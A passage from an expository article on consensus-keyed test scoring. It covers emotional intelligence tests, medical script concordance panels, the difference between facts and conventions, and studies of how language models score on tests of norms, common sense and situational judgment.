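| Emotional intelligence (MSCEIT) | 21 | 2,112 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Military leadership | 50 | 355 | 0.96 | Above 0.99 |

The lowest figure, 0.72, rises to an estimated 0.95 after a correction for random error in both sets of averages.

These correlations are good evidence that a large group of test takers can reproduce an expert consensus key, but weaker evidence that either key is right, since experts and novices can share a mistake. A high correlation can also hide disagreement about which response is best. Suppose experts give four possible actions average ratings of 2, 3, 8 and 7, while novices give them 2, 3, 7 and 8. The two sets correlate at 0.96 because both groups rate the same two actions low, even though they disagree about which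 action is best. This disagreement matters most when test takers have to pick the single best response.

A better test is to compare consensus scores with independent outcomes. Legree and colleagues scored soldiers' knowledge of safe driving by consensus and compared the scores with accident records. Soldiers closer to the consensus had been in fewer crashes, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.20. These correlations are small, but the researchers note that intelligence and other abilities also predict crashes very poorly. In another study, Air Force recruits took a set of six tests scored by consensus, on subjects such as how often people use certain words in conversation. The results correlated at 0.54 with a conventional measure of general mental ability, or an estimated 0.80 after correcting for the recruits' narrow range of ability.

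In one of those six tests, people had to continue sequences of Xs and Os that followed no rule. No continuation was correct, so the only possible key was the most common answer. Scores on this test were still related to general mental ability. More able people seem to give the typical answer more often even when no answer is correct, so a correlation between consensus scores and ability doesn't show that the consensus answers are true.

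The argument for replacing experts with novices fails if the average rating shifts as people learn. Legree and colleagues looked for such a shift in the test of military leadership, where the novices were cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and the experts were lieutenant colonels with an average of 18 years' service. The average ratings of the top quarter of cadets were almost the same as the colonels'. Those of the bottom quarter still had a correlation of 0.85 with the colonels' but were closer to the middle of the scale. On the researchers' fitted line, an action that the colonels rated 9 would get about 6.7 from the bottom quarter, and one that the colonels rated 2 would get about 4.6.

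A key based on the weakest cadets would therefore rank the actions in much the same order, but with distance scoring it would penalise a colonel's confident 9. Part of the difference between strong and weak cadets comes from the way the groups were formed, because the scores used to separate them were measures of agreement. Legree and colleagues conclude that the centre of the ratings moves mainly between complete novices and people with some experience. After that, experience mostly reduces the scatter.

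They also name situations where the method is likely to fail. Asking students about a subject they have not yet studied will not be very useful, because academic knowledge comes from instruction, not everyday experience. The method is also less likely to work when new information has reached only the experts or only the non-experts, or when a field is changing its basic ideas. In those cases, people with less knowledge would tend to make the same errors, and averaging their answers would leave those errors in the answer key.

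### What happens when the panel changes?

In medical education, the evidence is mixed on whether agreement with specialists reflects knowledge. In the radiation oncology study described earlier, specialists scored higher on average than residents, who scored higher than students. Lambert and colleagues also found that scores rose during residency, from 68.9 for residents in their first three years to 76.5 for those in their last two. One student, who had spent a month in radiation oncology and another in medical oncology, scored 74.9, far above the other students.

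One would expect these results if the panel's answers are right and doctors gradually learn them. But residents also learn to think like the doctors who train them, so they would move towards the panel's answers even if some were wrong. Lambert and colleagues drew their panel from Quebec's specialists, most of whom practised in university hospitals, and the residents trained in the same province.

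A study by Charlin, a co-author of the radiation oncology paper, suggests that this second kind of learning has some effect. Eighty family medicine residents took a 72-question test, which the researchers scored against two panels, one of 29 family physicians who taught and one of 29 who did not. The residents' average score was 4.3 points out of 100 higher when scored against the teachers, but their ranking was very similar under both panels.

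Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of panelists’ experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, varied the panel's experience instead. They gave 935 French medical students 30 questions on cardiology and emergency medicine and scored the same answers against three panels of 20 doctors. The median score was 69.1 with a panel of residents, 67.1 with less experienced physicians and 65.4 with more experienced ones. The students got higher marks the closer the panel was to their own stage of training.

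That could mean that experienced doctors prefer somewhat different answers. It could also mean that they agree more with each other. The script concordance rule gives partial credit for every answer a panel member chose, so a divided panel spreads credit across more answers. The medians alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Peyrony and colleagues regard the differences as small and suggest that less experienced doctors could serve on panels. The differences matter more for individual students. Replacing the residents with the most experienced panel lowered students' scores by 3.7 points on average, but for about 95% of students the change fell between a loss of 11.5 points and a gain of 4.1. If a school set a pass mark, some students would pass or fail depending on who was on the panel.

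In this study, students who had trained in cardiology or emergency medicine scored no higher than those who had not, unlike the radiation oncology student with practical experience. The researchers suggest that their questions may have been too general to detect such training. The test was also less reliable than the one in radiation oncology. Its internal consistency, a measure of how consistently people score across a test's questions, was between 0.43 and 0.53 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.90 for the radiation oncology test.

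### Facts and conventions

All these arguments treat the group's answer as an estimate, but what it estimates depends on the question. Whether Burton played Spartacus is a fact about a film. He didn't, and that would still be true if everyone believed he did. The meaning of "skunk" is a convention, so if all English speakers used the word for a different animal, it would mean that animal.

One way to tell whether consensus makes an answer right is to ask whether the whole community could be wrong about it. A community's shared expectations make a greeting polite among its own members, so it can't be wrong about which greetings are polite in the same way that it can be wrong about how a disease spreads, how fast it is safe to drive in the rain, or what a stranger was feeling when someone took her photograph.

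When a test asks about facts, predicting the majority's answer is useful only when the majority is right. A language model that reproduced the majority's answers to the general knowledge questions would be wrong about Spartacus. But a test of conventions, such as word meanings, should measure how well the test-taker predicts the majority's answer. Someone who knows what nearly all speakers mean by a word knows what the word means, and a model that predicts this correctly has that knowledge too, however it acquired it.

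*Jury Theorems* adds a condition that applies in both cases. The theorems make sense only if the right answer doesn't depend on the vote itself. Conventions can meet this condition if they exist before the vote. English speakers had settled the meaning of "skunk" before any test maker questioned a sample of them, so the majority answer in the sample estimates how the wider community uses the word. That estimate can be wrong if the sample is small or comes from a different community, as the Oxford professors did in the example of colonial vocabulary.

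Anthropologists face the same ambiguity. *Cultural consensus theory*, a guide to the method developed by Romney and colleagues, describes the method's results as estimates of the "culturally appropriate or correct" answers. Appropriate and correct answers are the same for etiquette but can differ for questions such as how polio spreads. When they differ, a high competence score shows that a person knows the local belief.

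Even where a convention exists, the wording of a question can cause someone who knows the convention to score badly. A person may know that most people disapprove of reading in church and still see nothing wrong with it. If the test asks for the person's own opinion and scores it by distance from the average, an honest answer loses marks. If it asks what most people think, the same person can score well. The majority can also settle only the second question, because its disapproval establishes that there is a norm against reading in church but not that reading there is morally wrong.

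Many items on tests with consensus keys combine facts and conventions. In the example of the squad leader and the tent, whether the soldiers stay dry is a fact, while whether they will think the order fair depends partly on their army's conventions. In a script concordance question, test-takers judge how a new finding changes the likelihood of a diagnosis. Records of similar patients could settle this, but specialists may also follow local habits in their answers. Agreement among viewers of a photograph is good evidence of which emotion an actor's posed expression conventionally signals, but it is only an estimate of what someone photographed during a real event felt.

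## What did the dispute over emotional intelligence tests establish?

Psychologists have debated consensus keys most extensively for tests of emotional intelligence. Critics of the first tests showed that changing the key could change who scored well, and that scoring by agreement measures exceptional skill poorly. The developers replied that a large crowd and a panel of researchers gave nearly the same answers. But in 2025 they dropped consensus keys from a new version of their test.

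### Why the developers asked everybody

Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (1999), in *Emotional intelligence meets traditional standards for an intelligence*, set out three standards that emotional intelligence must meet to count as an intelligence. It should consist of abilities, those abilities should correlate with each other and with intelligences that psychologists already recognise without merely duplicating them, and they should develop with age and experience. To show that emotional intelligence met these standards, they built the Multi-Factor Emotional Intelligence Scale (MEIS), a set of 12 tasks ranging from recognising emotions in faces to understanding how feelings change over time. They gave it to 503 adults and 229 adolescents. People who did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and adults outscored adolescents.

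Results from emotional intelligence tests count as evidence of an ability only if some answers are better than others. The developers mainly used proportion scoring with a general consensus key. They also tried an expert key, for which two of them answered the questions themselves.

Their case for the general key began with Darwin's idea that emotional expressions evolved, and with research by the psychologist Paul Ekman suggesting that people everywhere recognise the same facial expressions. If emotional signals have a shared meaning, then most people should be able to read them, and the most common reading should be the right one. This argument is more convincing for a frightened face than for other parts of the test, such as how to keep in touch with a former colleague, where evolution gives little reason to trust the majority's answer.

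### Two keys that ranked people differently

Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews (2001) gave the MEIS to 704 US Air Force trainees, who also took tests of cognitive ability and a personality questionnaire. They scored the same answers with both keys. Like the developers, they found that the tasks correlated positively with each other. But the general factors they extracted from the two sets of scores, which capture what all the tasks have in common, correlated at only 0.26. If the scores follow a normal distribution, someone in the top half under one key has about a 58% chance of being in the top half under the other, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

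Women scored higher than men with the general key but lower with the expert key. Both experts were men, which may have contributed to this reversal, but two people are too few to tell. Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews concluded that at least one of the scoring methods had to be abandoned.

The developers replied in the same journal. In *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (2001), Mayer, Salovey and colleagues pointed out that the figure of 0.26 came from converting the scores into factors. Before that step, the overall scores from the two keys correlated at 0.48. The correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.78 for three of the test's four parts, but the correlation for the fourth, perceiving emotions, was 0.02. This weakens the critics' main figure but creates a different problem for the developers, because the part where the two keys barely correlated included the faces, where the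 argument from evolution should work best.

Mayer and colleagues blamed the expert key. They argued that individual experts are unreliable and that two experts were never meant to provide a final standard. They then asked 21 members of an international society of emotion researchers to answer all 141 questions on the MEIS's successor, the MSCEIT. Scores from these experts' key correlated at 0.98 with scores from a general key, as mentioned earlier.

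That result removed the contradiction between the keys, but it is weaker evidence that the answers are correct than it seems. Even if the 21 researchers had no special skill, their most common answer would usually match the crowd's. On the photographed face that 60% of people call sad and 20% call scared, a random group of 21 would nearly always choose "sad" most often. Similarly, the average ratings of about 20 ordinary people come close to those of a very large group, even when the raters agree only weakly. A close match between the keys is therefore to be expected whether the experts knew more than the crowd and agreed with it or knew no more than the crowd did.

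Wilhelm (2005), in *Measures of Emotional Intelligence*, similarly judged that agreement between expert and general keys does not yet justify either. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, suspected that the developers had achieved this agreement by choosing questions on which experts and the public agree, which would lose the questions that could reveal what experts know. When Fiori and colleagues scored 729 people in French-speaking Belgium with both keys, the results correlated above 0.90 on 97 of the 141 questions, but on 12 questions the correlation was negative or close to zero.

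The critics acknowledged the better match in a rejoinder, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast* (2001), but still regarded scoring as a problem. Among other things, they objected that the developers had neglected how groups differ in what counts as normal social behaviour, and that a high score might reflect learned skills and cultural background instead of competence. Mayer and colleagues had themselves left open whether the general and expert keys would apply outside Western societies.

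### What could an expert know that the public doesn't?

Mayer and colleagues also defended the key by comparing it with ordinary intelligence tests. Some questions on the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, one of the most widely used, have an independent key, such as those that ask people to repeat a string of digits they hear. But the test makers had to judge the answers to vocabulary and comprehension questions. Two team members independently sorted the responses into groups and settled their differences, and the team then gave each group 0, 1 or 2 points for accuracy.

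This shows that respectable tests also rely on people's judgement. But the Wechsler team assessed how accurate each response was, and could check vocabulary answers in a dictionary. Scoring by general consensus doesn't involve assessing accuracy at all.

Mayer and colleagues admitted that emotion has no equivalent of a dictionary, but they expected this to change. They imagined committees drawing up a school curriculum on emotions, as scientists have done for physics and biology. This would make it easier to see where experts and the public differ. Until then, they thought, experts on emotion would mostly agree with everyone else, because they study people. Ordinary viewers can tell genuine smiles from tense, false ones, and experts do so more reliably.

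In physics, an experiment can show that a common belief is wrong, such as many young children's belief that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. Mayer and colleagues offered a possible parallel in psychology. Asked why Billy beat up Bobby, most people would probably say that Billy was unhappy with himself. But research at the time suggested that bullies tend to have high self-esteem, so the better answer may be that Billy felt very good about himself. A general consensus key would still give more credit to the popular answer, which counts against using one. Mayer and colleagues noted that psychologists would hesitate to call the popular answer wrong, because findings in their field are often disputed and later reversed. That uncertainty is a reason to leave the question out of the test rather than score it by majority opinion.

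### People who see what others miss

The bullying question is one example of a wider problem. The most popular answers always earn the top score, so a person who understands emotions better than the public loses marks whenever their answer differs from the public's.

Fiori and colleagues illustrate this with fake smiles, which they say only a small group of experts can reliably detect. That is a more pessimistic view of the public than Mayer and colleagues took, and if it is right, a skilled observer can lose many points. For example, a test with proportion scoring might have 40 faces. On 30 of them, people's answers split as they did for the photographed face, and "sad" is the right answer. The other ten are fake smiles that 90% of people call happy. The average person would score about 21 points. Someone who always gave the most popular answer would score 27, while someone who read all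 40 faces correctly would score 19.

A test scored by consensus can't include questions that most people get wrong, because the key would contain the wrong answer. On other ability tests, test makers use such questions to distinguish the very able from the merely competent. Routine checks may also remove questions that reward unusual insight. If the test maker drops questions on which high scorers do badly, these questions are likely to look faulty, because the high scorers are the people who best match the crowd on everything else.

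The developers responded to this with the expert key. If 14 of 21 experts recognise a smile as fake, a person who spots it earns 0.67 and a person who is fooled earns at most 0.33. The key works only if the experts have the skill being tested, and people who publish research on emotion are not necessarily good at reading faces. It also needs questions on which experts and the public disagree. Fiori and colleagues recommended choosing more of these, so that the match between the expert and consensus keys would fall between the 0.26 of the MEIS and the 0.98 of the MSCEIT.

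Some questions have no single best answer. As Fiori and colleagues point out, hiding anger at a supervisor's criticism may be wise for someone who wants to stay on good terms with the supervisor but unwise for someone who wants to protect their self-esteem. Unless a question states the person's goal, test takers score higher if they assume the same goal as the people who set the answer key, even when those people are experts.

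### Does a high score show intelligence or conformity?

Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews suggested that the MEIS might measure how well people fit in with those around them. Fitting in is useful, but it depends on the group as well as the individual, so they thought calling it an intelligence was misleading. The emotionally intelligent person may instead be a writer or artist who finds a new way to express a feeling.

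In reply, Mayer and colleagues distinguished convergent thinking, the capacity to find a correct answer, from conventional thinking, which is limited to the usual point of view. Most intelligence tests measure convergent thinking. In a reading test, the right answer is the point that other competent readers took from the passage, and nobody considers those readers conformists. Mayer and colleagues added that originality depends on the same shared knowledge. In one study of creativity, participants wrote stories combining three emotions. One participant, given serenity, bewilderment and impulsiveness, wrote about someone on a peaceful cliff top who feels a sudden urge to jump. The story earned high ratings for creativity, and it works because the writer knew what readers would understand by each emotion.

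The reply shows that knowing how most people react has some value, even to an artist, but not that MSCEIT scores measure the ability to work out what a particular person feels. Someone who reads a face accurately and someone who guesses what most viewers would say give the same answer whenever the majority is right. The same ambiguity arises with language models such as GPT-4, which researchers have since tested on the MSCEIT.

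Other evidence could help separate the two explanations. According to Wilhelm, people taking an ability test should do worse with less time or effort, should not be able to raise their scores when told to make a good impression, and should improve when they retake the test. He found that researchers had not thoroughly checked whether this was true of emotional intelligence tests. In the one result he cites, people did not improve when they retook the MEIS. Their scores fell on nine of the 12 tasks and stayed the same on the other three.

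Wilhelm also cites a review of many studies in which MEIS scores correlated at 0.33 with general mental ability. Some correlation is expected if the MEIS measures an ability. But the Air Force study with random Xs and Os suggested that more able people tend to give typical answers even when no answer is correct, so conformity could also explain the correlation.

### Why the MSCEIT was too easy

The critics pointed out in their 2001 rejoinder that the developers' test was less precise for people with high ability. Fiori and colleagues examined this in detail using item response theory, a family of statistical models that put people's ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. A question is most informative about people whose ability is close to its difficulty. For example, simple sums can identify children who haven't learned to add, but they can't rank mathematicians.

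Fiori and colleagues gave 2 points for the answer most experts chose, 1 point for a neighbouring answer on the five-point scale, and 0 for anything else. They then estimated each question's difficulty and each person's ability. In all four parts of the MSCEIT, the questions were most informative about people more than one standard deviation below the average, roughly the lowest sixth of the population. People of average and high ability mostly gave the same answers. The researchers concluded that the test could help identify people with weak emotional skills, but that employers should not rely on it to distinguish good candidates from average ones.

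Consensus scoring helps to explain the result. When most people agree on the answer to a question, the scoring key is clear, but the question is easy because most people get it right. Questions that people disagree on may be harder, but their scoring key is less trustworthy.

The perception questions asked test takers to rate how strongly each emotion was present in a face or picture. On 43 of the 50 questions, the most common answer was "not at all", so someone who gave that answer every time would have matched the consensus on 86% of them.

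### Does the scoring rule matter?

Scores also depend on how the test maker turns agreement into points. In *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests*, MacCann, Roberts and colleagues (2004) scored 102 people's answers to two MSCEIT tasks, one with faces and one with abstract designs, by five rules: proportion scoring, mode scoring, a more lenient version of mode scoring, and two versions of distance scoring. They then compared the rules by how consistent the scores were, how well they spread people out, and whether they correlated with other measures as expected.

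Proportion and mode scoring did best. Some of their weaknesses shrank when the researchers also applied the method of reciprocal averages. This method gives each answer a weight based on the average score of the people who chose it, recalculates everyone's score with these weights, and repeats until the weights stabilize. It can make scores more consistent, but because it starts from the consensus scores, it provides no independent check on whether the consensus was wrong.

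Even with the better rules, the two tasks correlated only weakly with acquired knowledge such as vocabulary, with the ability to visualise, and with personality traits related to concern for others. Wilhelm puts the correlations with visualisation at about 0.20. With 102 people, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.38, so the study's estimates of how strong these relationships are remain very uncertain.

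Wilhelm drew a different lesson from the comparison. The five rules did not produce similar enough scores to be interchangeable, and a test maker can't justify a rule just by showing that it is the most consistent. A rule can be consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much. The choice needs some other justification, and all five rules assume that the group is right.

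### The bias against smaller groups

Barchard and Russell proved that mode scoring puts a smaller group at a disadvantage when its most common answer differs from a larger group's, which is a reason to prefer proportion scoring.

Mode scoring gives a point for only one answer to each question, so a group's average on a question is the share of its members who chose that answer. That average is highest when the key is built from the group's own answers, because the point then goes to its most common answer. When test makers pool two groups that favor different answers, the larger group usually determines the key, so it keeps its highest possible average and the smaller group gets a lower average than it could have had.

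Suppose 60% of women and 30% of men label a face "sad", and everyone else labels it "scared". The table shows the average scores when the reference group is mostly women and when it is mostly men.

| Reference group | Keyed answer under mode scoring | Mode scoring: women | Mode scoring: men | Proportion scoring: women | Proportion scoring: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 women, 200 men | Sad | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
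| 200 women, 800 men | Scared | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

Each person's answer is the same in both rows, yet under mode scoring, women score 0.30 higher than men in the first row and 0.30 lower in the second. A researcher who saw only the scores could mistake either result for a difference in ability.

Barchard and Russell considered two remedies. The first is to score each group against its own key and scale the results so that all groups have the same average. This assumes that the groups are equally skilled, which is plainly false if one of them consists of experts. It also requires a large sample of each group, and using sex or ethnicity to score a job applicant may be illegal. The second is to have an expert panel set the key, but if men and women on the panel answer differently, whichever sex is in the minority on the panel faces the same disadvantage.

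They recommended proportion scoring because it doesn't necessarily put a smaller group at a disadvantage. Their example of groups A and B showed that a group can even score slightly higher with another group's key than with its own. They saw no reason why smaller groups should usually score lower, except when disagreement is extreme. If everyone in one group chooses one answer and everyone in the other chooses another, the larger group must score higher. They thought this was unlikely on ability tests but possible when answers depend on values, and they advised researchers to check for it.

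This defence concerns a group's own average. The gap between two groups always moves in favour of the one that supplies more of the reference group, even with proportion scoring. Let aⱼ and bⱼ be the shares of groups A and B that choose answer j, and let w be group A's share of the reference group. Answer j then earns waⱼ + (1 − w)bⱼ, and group A's lead over group B is

Σ(aⱼ − bⱼ)(waⱼ + (1 − w)bⱼ).

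This lead grows with w at a constant rate of Σ(aⱼ − bⱼ)², which is above zero unless the groups answer identically. In the example, the rate is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, so raising women's share of the reference group from 20% to 80% moves the gap by about 0.11 in their favour, compared with 0.60 under mode scoring. Proportion scoring makes the problem much smaller but doesn't remove it, and small differences in the same direction can add up over many questions.

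### A key settled by discussion

The MSCEIT 2, the revised test of 2025, uses veridical scoring, in which a panel decides the correct answers by discussing them in light of published research. The test's developers, Mayer and colleagues, credit their critics Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews with proposing this method.

The eight psychologists on the panel came from North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. They had a manual of 12 to 22 pages for each of the test's four parts. They could give each possible answer to the 159 questions full or no credit, and on some questions partial credit. After a pilot study, the developers sent eight doubtful questions back to the panel, which removed six.

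This procedure solves several problems the critics had raised. If research shows that most people are wrong about bullies, the panel can give full credit to the less popular answer. The size of a group in the reference sample no longer affects which answers earn credit, and a popular answer no longer earns more on questions where more people chose it. The developers also compared answers to each question between women and men and among four racial and ethnic groups, and removed seven questions as potentially unfair.

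The answers still depend heavily on agreement. A manual can only summarise research, and some findings about facial expressions come from asking people what a face shows. Where the findings don't cover a particular scene or photograph, the panel has to use its judgement, and eight people who discuss a question can persuade each other of a wrong answer. Removing the questions that experts dispute may exclude some of the hardest problems in understanding emotions. None of the five studies in the paper checked the panel's answers against an independent key, such as reports from the people portrayed.

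The developers also revised the test on statistical grounds. They withdrew the partial credit that the panel had given some answers to the video questions, because those questions were too easy, and removed most questions that were only weakly related to the test's general factor. Both steps are common in test development, but neither shows which answers are right.

Changing the key was not enough to make the test good at measuring exceptional skill. The revised version, which has 83 scored questions, is still less precise for high scorers. On its scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 8.8 points either way for a person who scores 85 and 14.7 for one who scores 130. The developers had tried to make the precision more even, and they suspect that tests of how well people understand others may generally have this weakness.

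Mayer and colleagues gave the old and new tests to 221 people, about two weeks apart. The overall scores correlated at 0.69 after corrections for measurement error and for the group's narrow range of ability, so the two tests share about half of their variance. For understanding emotions, the correlation was 0.93, so the new key can't have changed people's rankings much on that part. The correlation was 0.61 for managing emotions, 0.41 for perceiving them, and 0.29 for relating them to thoughts and sensations, a part the developers had changed heavily. Since almost every question was new and many had a new format, these correlations can't show how much of the difference comes from the key. To find out, researchers would have to score the same answers to the new test with both the panel's key and a consensus key.

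## How do language models score on tests keyed by agreement?

Language models have outscored nearly everyone on some tests whose answers are set by consensus, and they have done best at predicting how Americans rate everyday behaviour. On yes-or-no questions about common sense, however, most models have done worse than the typical person, and on a test of clinical reasoning they have done worse than experienced doctors.

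### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

In a study of social norms, Strimling and colleagues recruited 555 Americans with a balance of ages, political views and education. Each person rated 50 scenarios chosen at random from a set that also numbered 555. In May 2025 the researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average American rating of every scenario. On the scale from 0 to 9, its estimates differed from the actual averages by a mean of 0.68 points, a smaller error than that of any participant.

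In August 2025 the researchers repeated the test with three newer models:

| Model | People it beat, with decimals | People it beat, whole numbers | Mean error, with decimals | Mean error, whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

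People could answer only in whole numbers, but the models could use two decimals, which helps when the average is something like 6.43. The whole-number columns correct for this by rounding the models' answers, and GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 people. Because some people might have drawn harder scenarios, the researchers also compared each participant with the models on that participant's own 50 scenarios and got nearly the same results.

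More importantly, the models had to estimate the average rating, while people gave their own. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate a behaviour's appropriateness mostly report a norm they believe others share. That is plausible for shouting in church but less so for flirting on a bus, where people may knowingly disagree with the majority. Participants would probably have come closer to the average if the researchers had asked them to guess it, but nobody knows how much closer. The results therefore show that the models' predictions were closer to the average than people's own opinions were, but not that the models can predict American norms better than Americans can.

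Some of the models' errors were large. Participants gave reading in church an average rating of 6.43, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, and Claude Sonnet 4 was even further off. Strimling and colleagues suspect that participants had hymns and scripture in mind, while the models' estimates fit someone reading privately during the service. All four models rated kissing at the movies too high and mumbling there too low. GPT-4.5 underestimated the rating for waving to a friend in one's own room by 4.7 points, while the other three slightly overestimated it.

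Across all scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. By a rough calculation, inaccuracy in the answer key accounts for about 0.1 of this. Only about 40 people rated each scenario, so their average is slightly off, which shifts every model's measured error in the same direction. The rest of the correlation suggests that the models share some biases, so averaging several models' answers would remove less error than averaging those of equally accurate but independent judges.

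### Putting the same questions to people and models

The study of common sense by Nguyen and colleagues avoids the difference in instructions by asking people and models the same two questions about each statement: whether they agreed with it, and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers measured how often each respondent's own opinion matched the human majority's and how often they predicted that majority correctly. The score is the square root of the product of these two rates. Someone who matched the majority on 81% of statements and predicted it on 64% would score 72%.

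Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person. The best, Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x22B, scored 82.3% and outscored 64.5% of people. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model in early 2024, outscored only about a third of them, and Meta's LLaMA-2-13B outscored almost nobody. Each person had judged only 50 of the 4,407 statements, so the researchers compared each model with each person on that person's 50.

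A respondent who always gave and predicted the majority's answer would score 100%, so even the best models often failed to give the typical answer. Asking them to predict most people's answer instead of giving their own made little difference, because they answered the same way both times in about nine cases out of ten. The two answers differed mostly on sayings. For example, Claude 3 Opus disagreed that "eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. Almost all the models did better on statements of fact than on figures of speech.

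The answer format probably explains part of the contrast with the results on social norms. Under distance scoring, a slightly wrong rating loses only a little credit, but a yes-or-no answer either matches the majority or doesn't. Of the 21 people who judged the saying about showing up, 12 (57%) agreed. A model that estimated the share at 45% would be only 12 percentage points off but still give the wrong answer. Close votes also make the key unreliable. If two of those 12 people had answered differently, the majority would have disagreed with the saying.

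The participants were Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and may not be typical of the country. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024. They also included GPT-5, which had no clear lead over much smaller and older models.

### The same kind of norms in 90 societies

Models' success with American norms does not extend to differences between societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used ratings of 150 scenarios by 25,422 people in 90 societies. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating of each scenario on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

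The models' estimates differed less than half as much between societies as the survey ratings did. The models also often ranked the societies in the wrong order. For the average scenario, the correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies was between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model. The models did better on kissing and flirting, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ on these, and worse on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper.

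GPT-5's mean error was 0.87 points on this five-point range, or 17%. In the American study, the same version of GPT-5 had a mean error of 0.81 points on a nine-point range, or 9%. The comparison is rough because the scenarios and samples differed, but it suggests that GPT-5 erred more when estimating norms from around the world. On average, all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than the respondents did.

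When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth model's ratings were second closest to its estimates for the United States. A model that defaults to American norms could score well on a test with an American key but badly on the same test with another society's key.

Translating the questions into local languages helped only modestly. In one comparison, people in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, but none of the models reproduced that difference in either English or Arabic.

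On average, students made up 70% of the survey's respondents in each society, and the samples were not nationally representative. But the students' average ratings were almost the same as all respondents', and telling GPT-5 to predict students' ratings hardly improved its accuracy. The results also do not imply that individuals in each society would outscore the models, because people within a society also disagree with each other.

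### Choosing the best response at work

Situational judgment tests often take their right answers from a consensus of experts. In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (2024), Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues gave five chatbots a German test of teamwork with 12 situations. In one, two colleagues are arguing about how to do a shared task. The options are to bring in a mediator, postpone the discussion, try to refute the other person's arguments, or insist on one's own solution. Test takers choose the best and worst options.

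The key came from 109 consultants in team development, who had rated how effective each option was. A test-taker earns a point for each choice that matches theirs and loses one for choosing their best option as the worst, or the reverse. Scores therefore run from −24 to +24. The test's developers had not published the key, so the chatbots could not have looked it up.

The researchers tested each chatbot ten times and compared the results with the scores of 276 people applying for pilot training. The applicants averaged 14.2, with a standard deviation of 3.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4, about 1.6 standard deviations higher. Microsoft Copilot (17.5) and You.com's assistant (16.8) also scored above the applicants' average, while ChatGPT (14.5) and Gemini (13.9) scored about the same as the applicants.

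In one situation, the chatbots identified the worst option in all ten of their runs but never chose the best one. Of the applicants, 59% chose the best option.

Claude's errors varied little between runs. On average, it scored 4.6 points below the maximum, and 4 of those points came from four choices that it got wrong in all ten runs. Between 59% and 69% of applicants got each of those choices right.

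On 21 of the 24 choices, most applicants were right. Someone who always gave the applicants' most common answer would therefore have scored 21 if the other three answers earned nothing, or 18 if each of them lost a point. Claude's 19.4 lies in that range, so always giving the most common answer would have produced about the same lead over the average applicant. But Claude reached its score differently, because it gave the consultants' answer in at least nine runs out of ten on each of the three choices that most applicants got wrong.

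The test has only 12 situations, so a single question has a large effect on the total. It is also not very reliable for people, with an internal consistency between 0.44 and 0.67. The applicants were aged 18 to 29 and mostly men, and they had a strong reason to do well because they were competing for training places. Mittelstädt and colleagues think this made them harder to beat than the general public. A match with the consultants' ratings may also reflect Western ideas of teamwork.

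### GPT-4 on the MSCEIT

In *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the Russian edition of the MSCEIT, in the version before the 2025 revision. They left out the sections with pictures, which GPT-4 could not yet handle well, and ran the rest three times. Scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The last column of the table shows roughly how many people would score lower than GPT-4 if people's scores follow a normal distribution.

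| Part of the test | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Share of people beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding emotions | 124 | 128 | 117 | 87% to 97% |
| Managing emotions | 108 | 103 | 110 | 58% to 75% |
| Using emotions in thinking | 85 | 86 | 88 | 16% to 21% |

The low scores on using emotions came mainly from one of that part's two sections, which asks what feelings would help with a particular activity. GPT-4 scored between 73 and 81 on that section, and between 90 and 104 on the other, which relates emotions to sensations.

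GPT-4's answers were also less stable in these two sections, where at least one of the three runs gave a different answer on 40% of the questions, compared with 22% for the whole test. A model whose answers vary loses some of the advantage of always giving a typical answer. The questions themselves may also have contributed, since the test's developers later changed this part heavily.

In the third run, the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its answers to the sections on understanding emotions. Two psychologists sorted the explanations by how well they justified the answers. Five of the 19 correct answers came with explanations that gave no real reason, such as a paraphrase of the question. GPT-4 could thus give the answer in the key without a sensible reason for it, but three runs of one model are too few to show how often this happens.

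These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Schlegel and colleagues reported in 2025 that newer models outscored people, on average, on five other tests of emotional ability.

### Weighing new medical evidence

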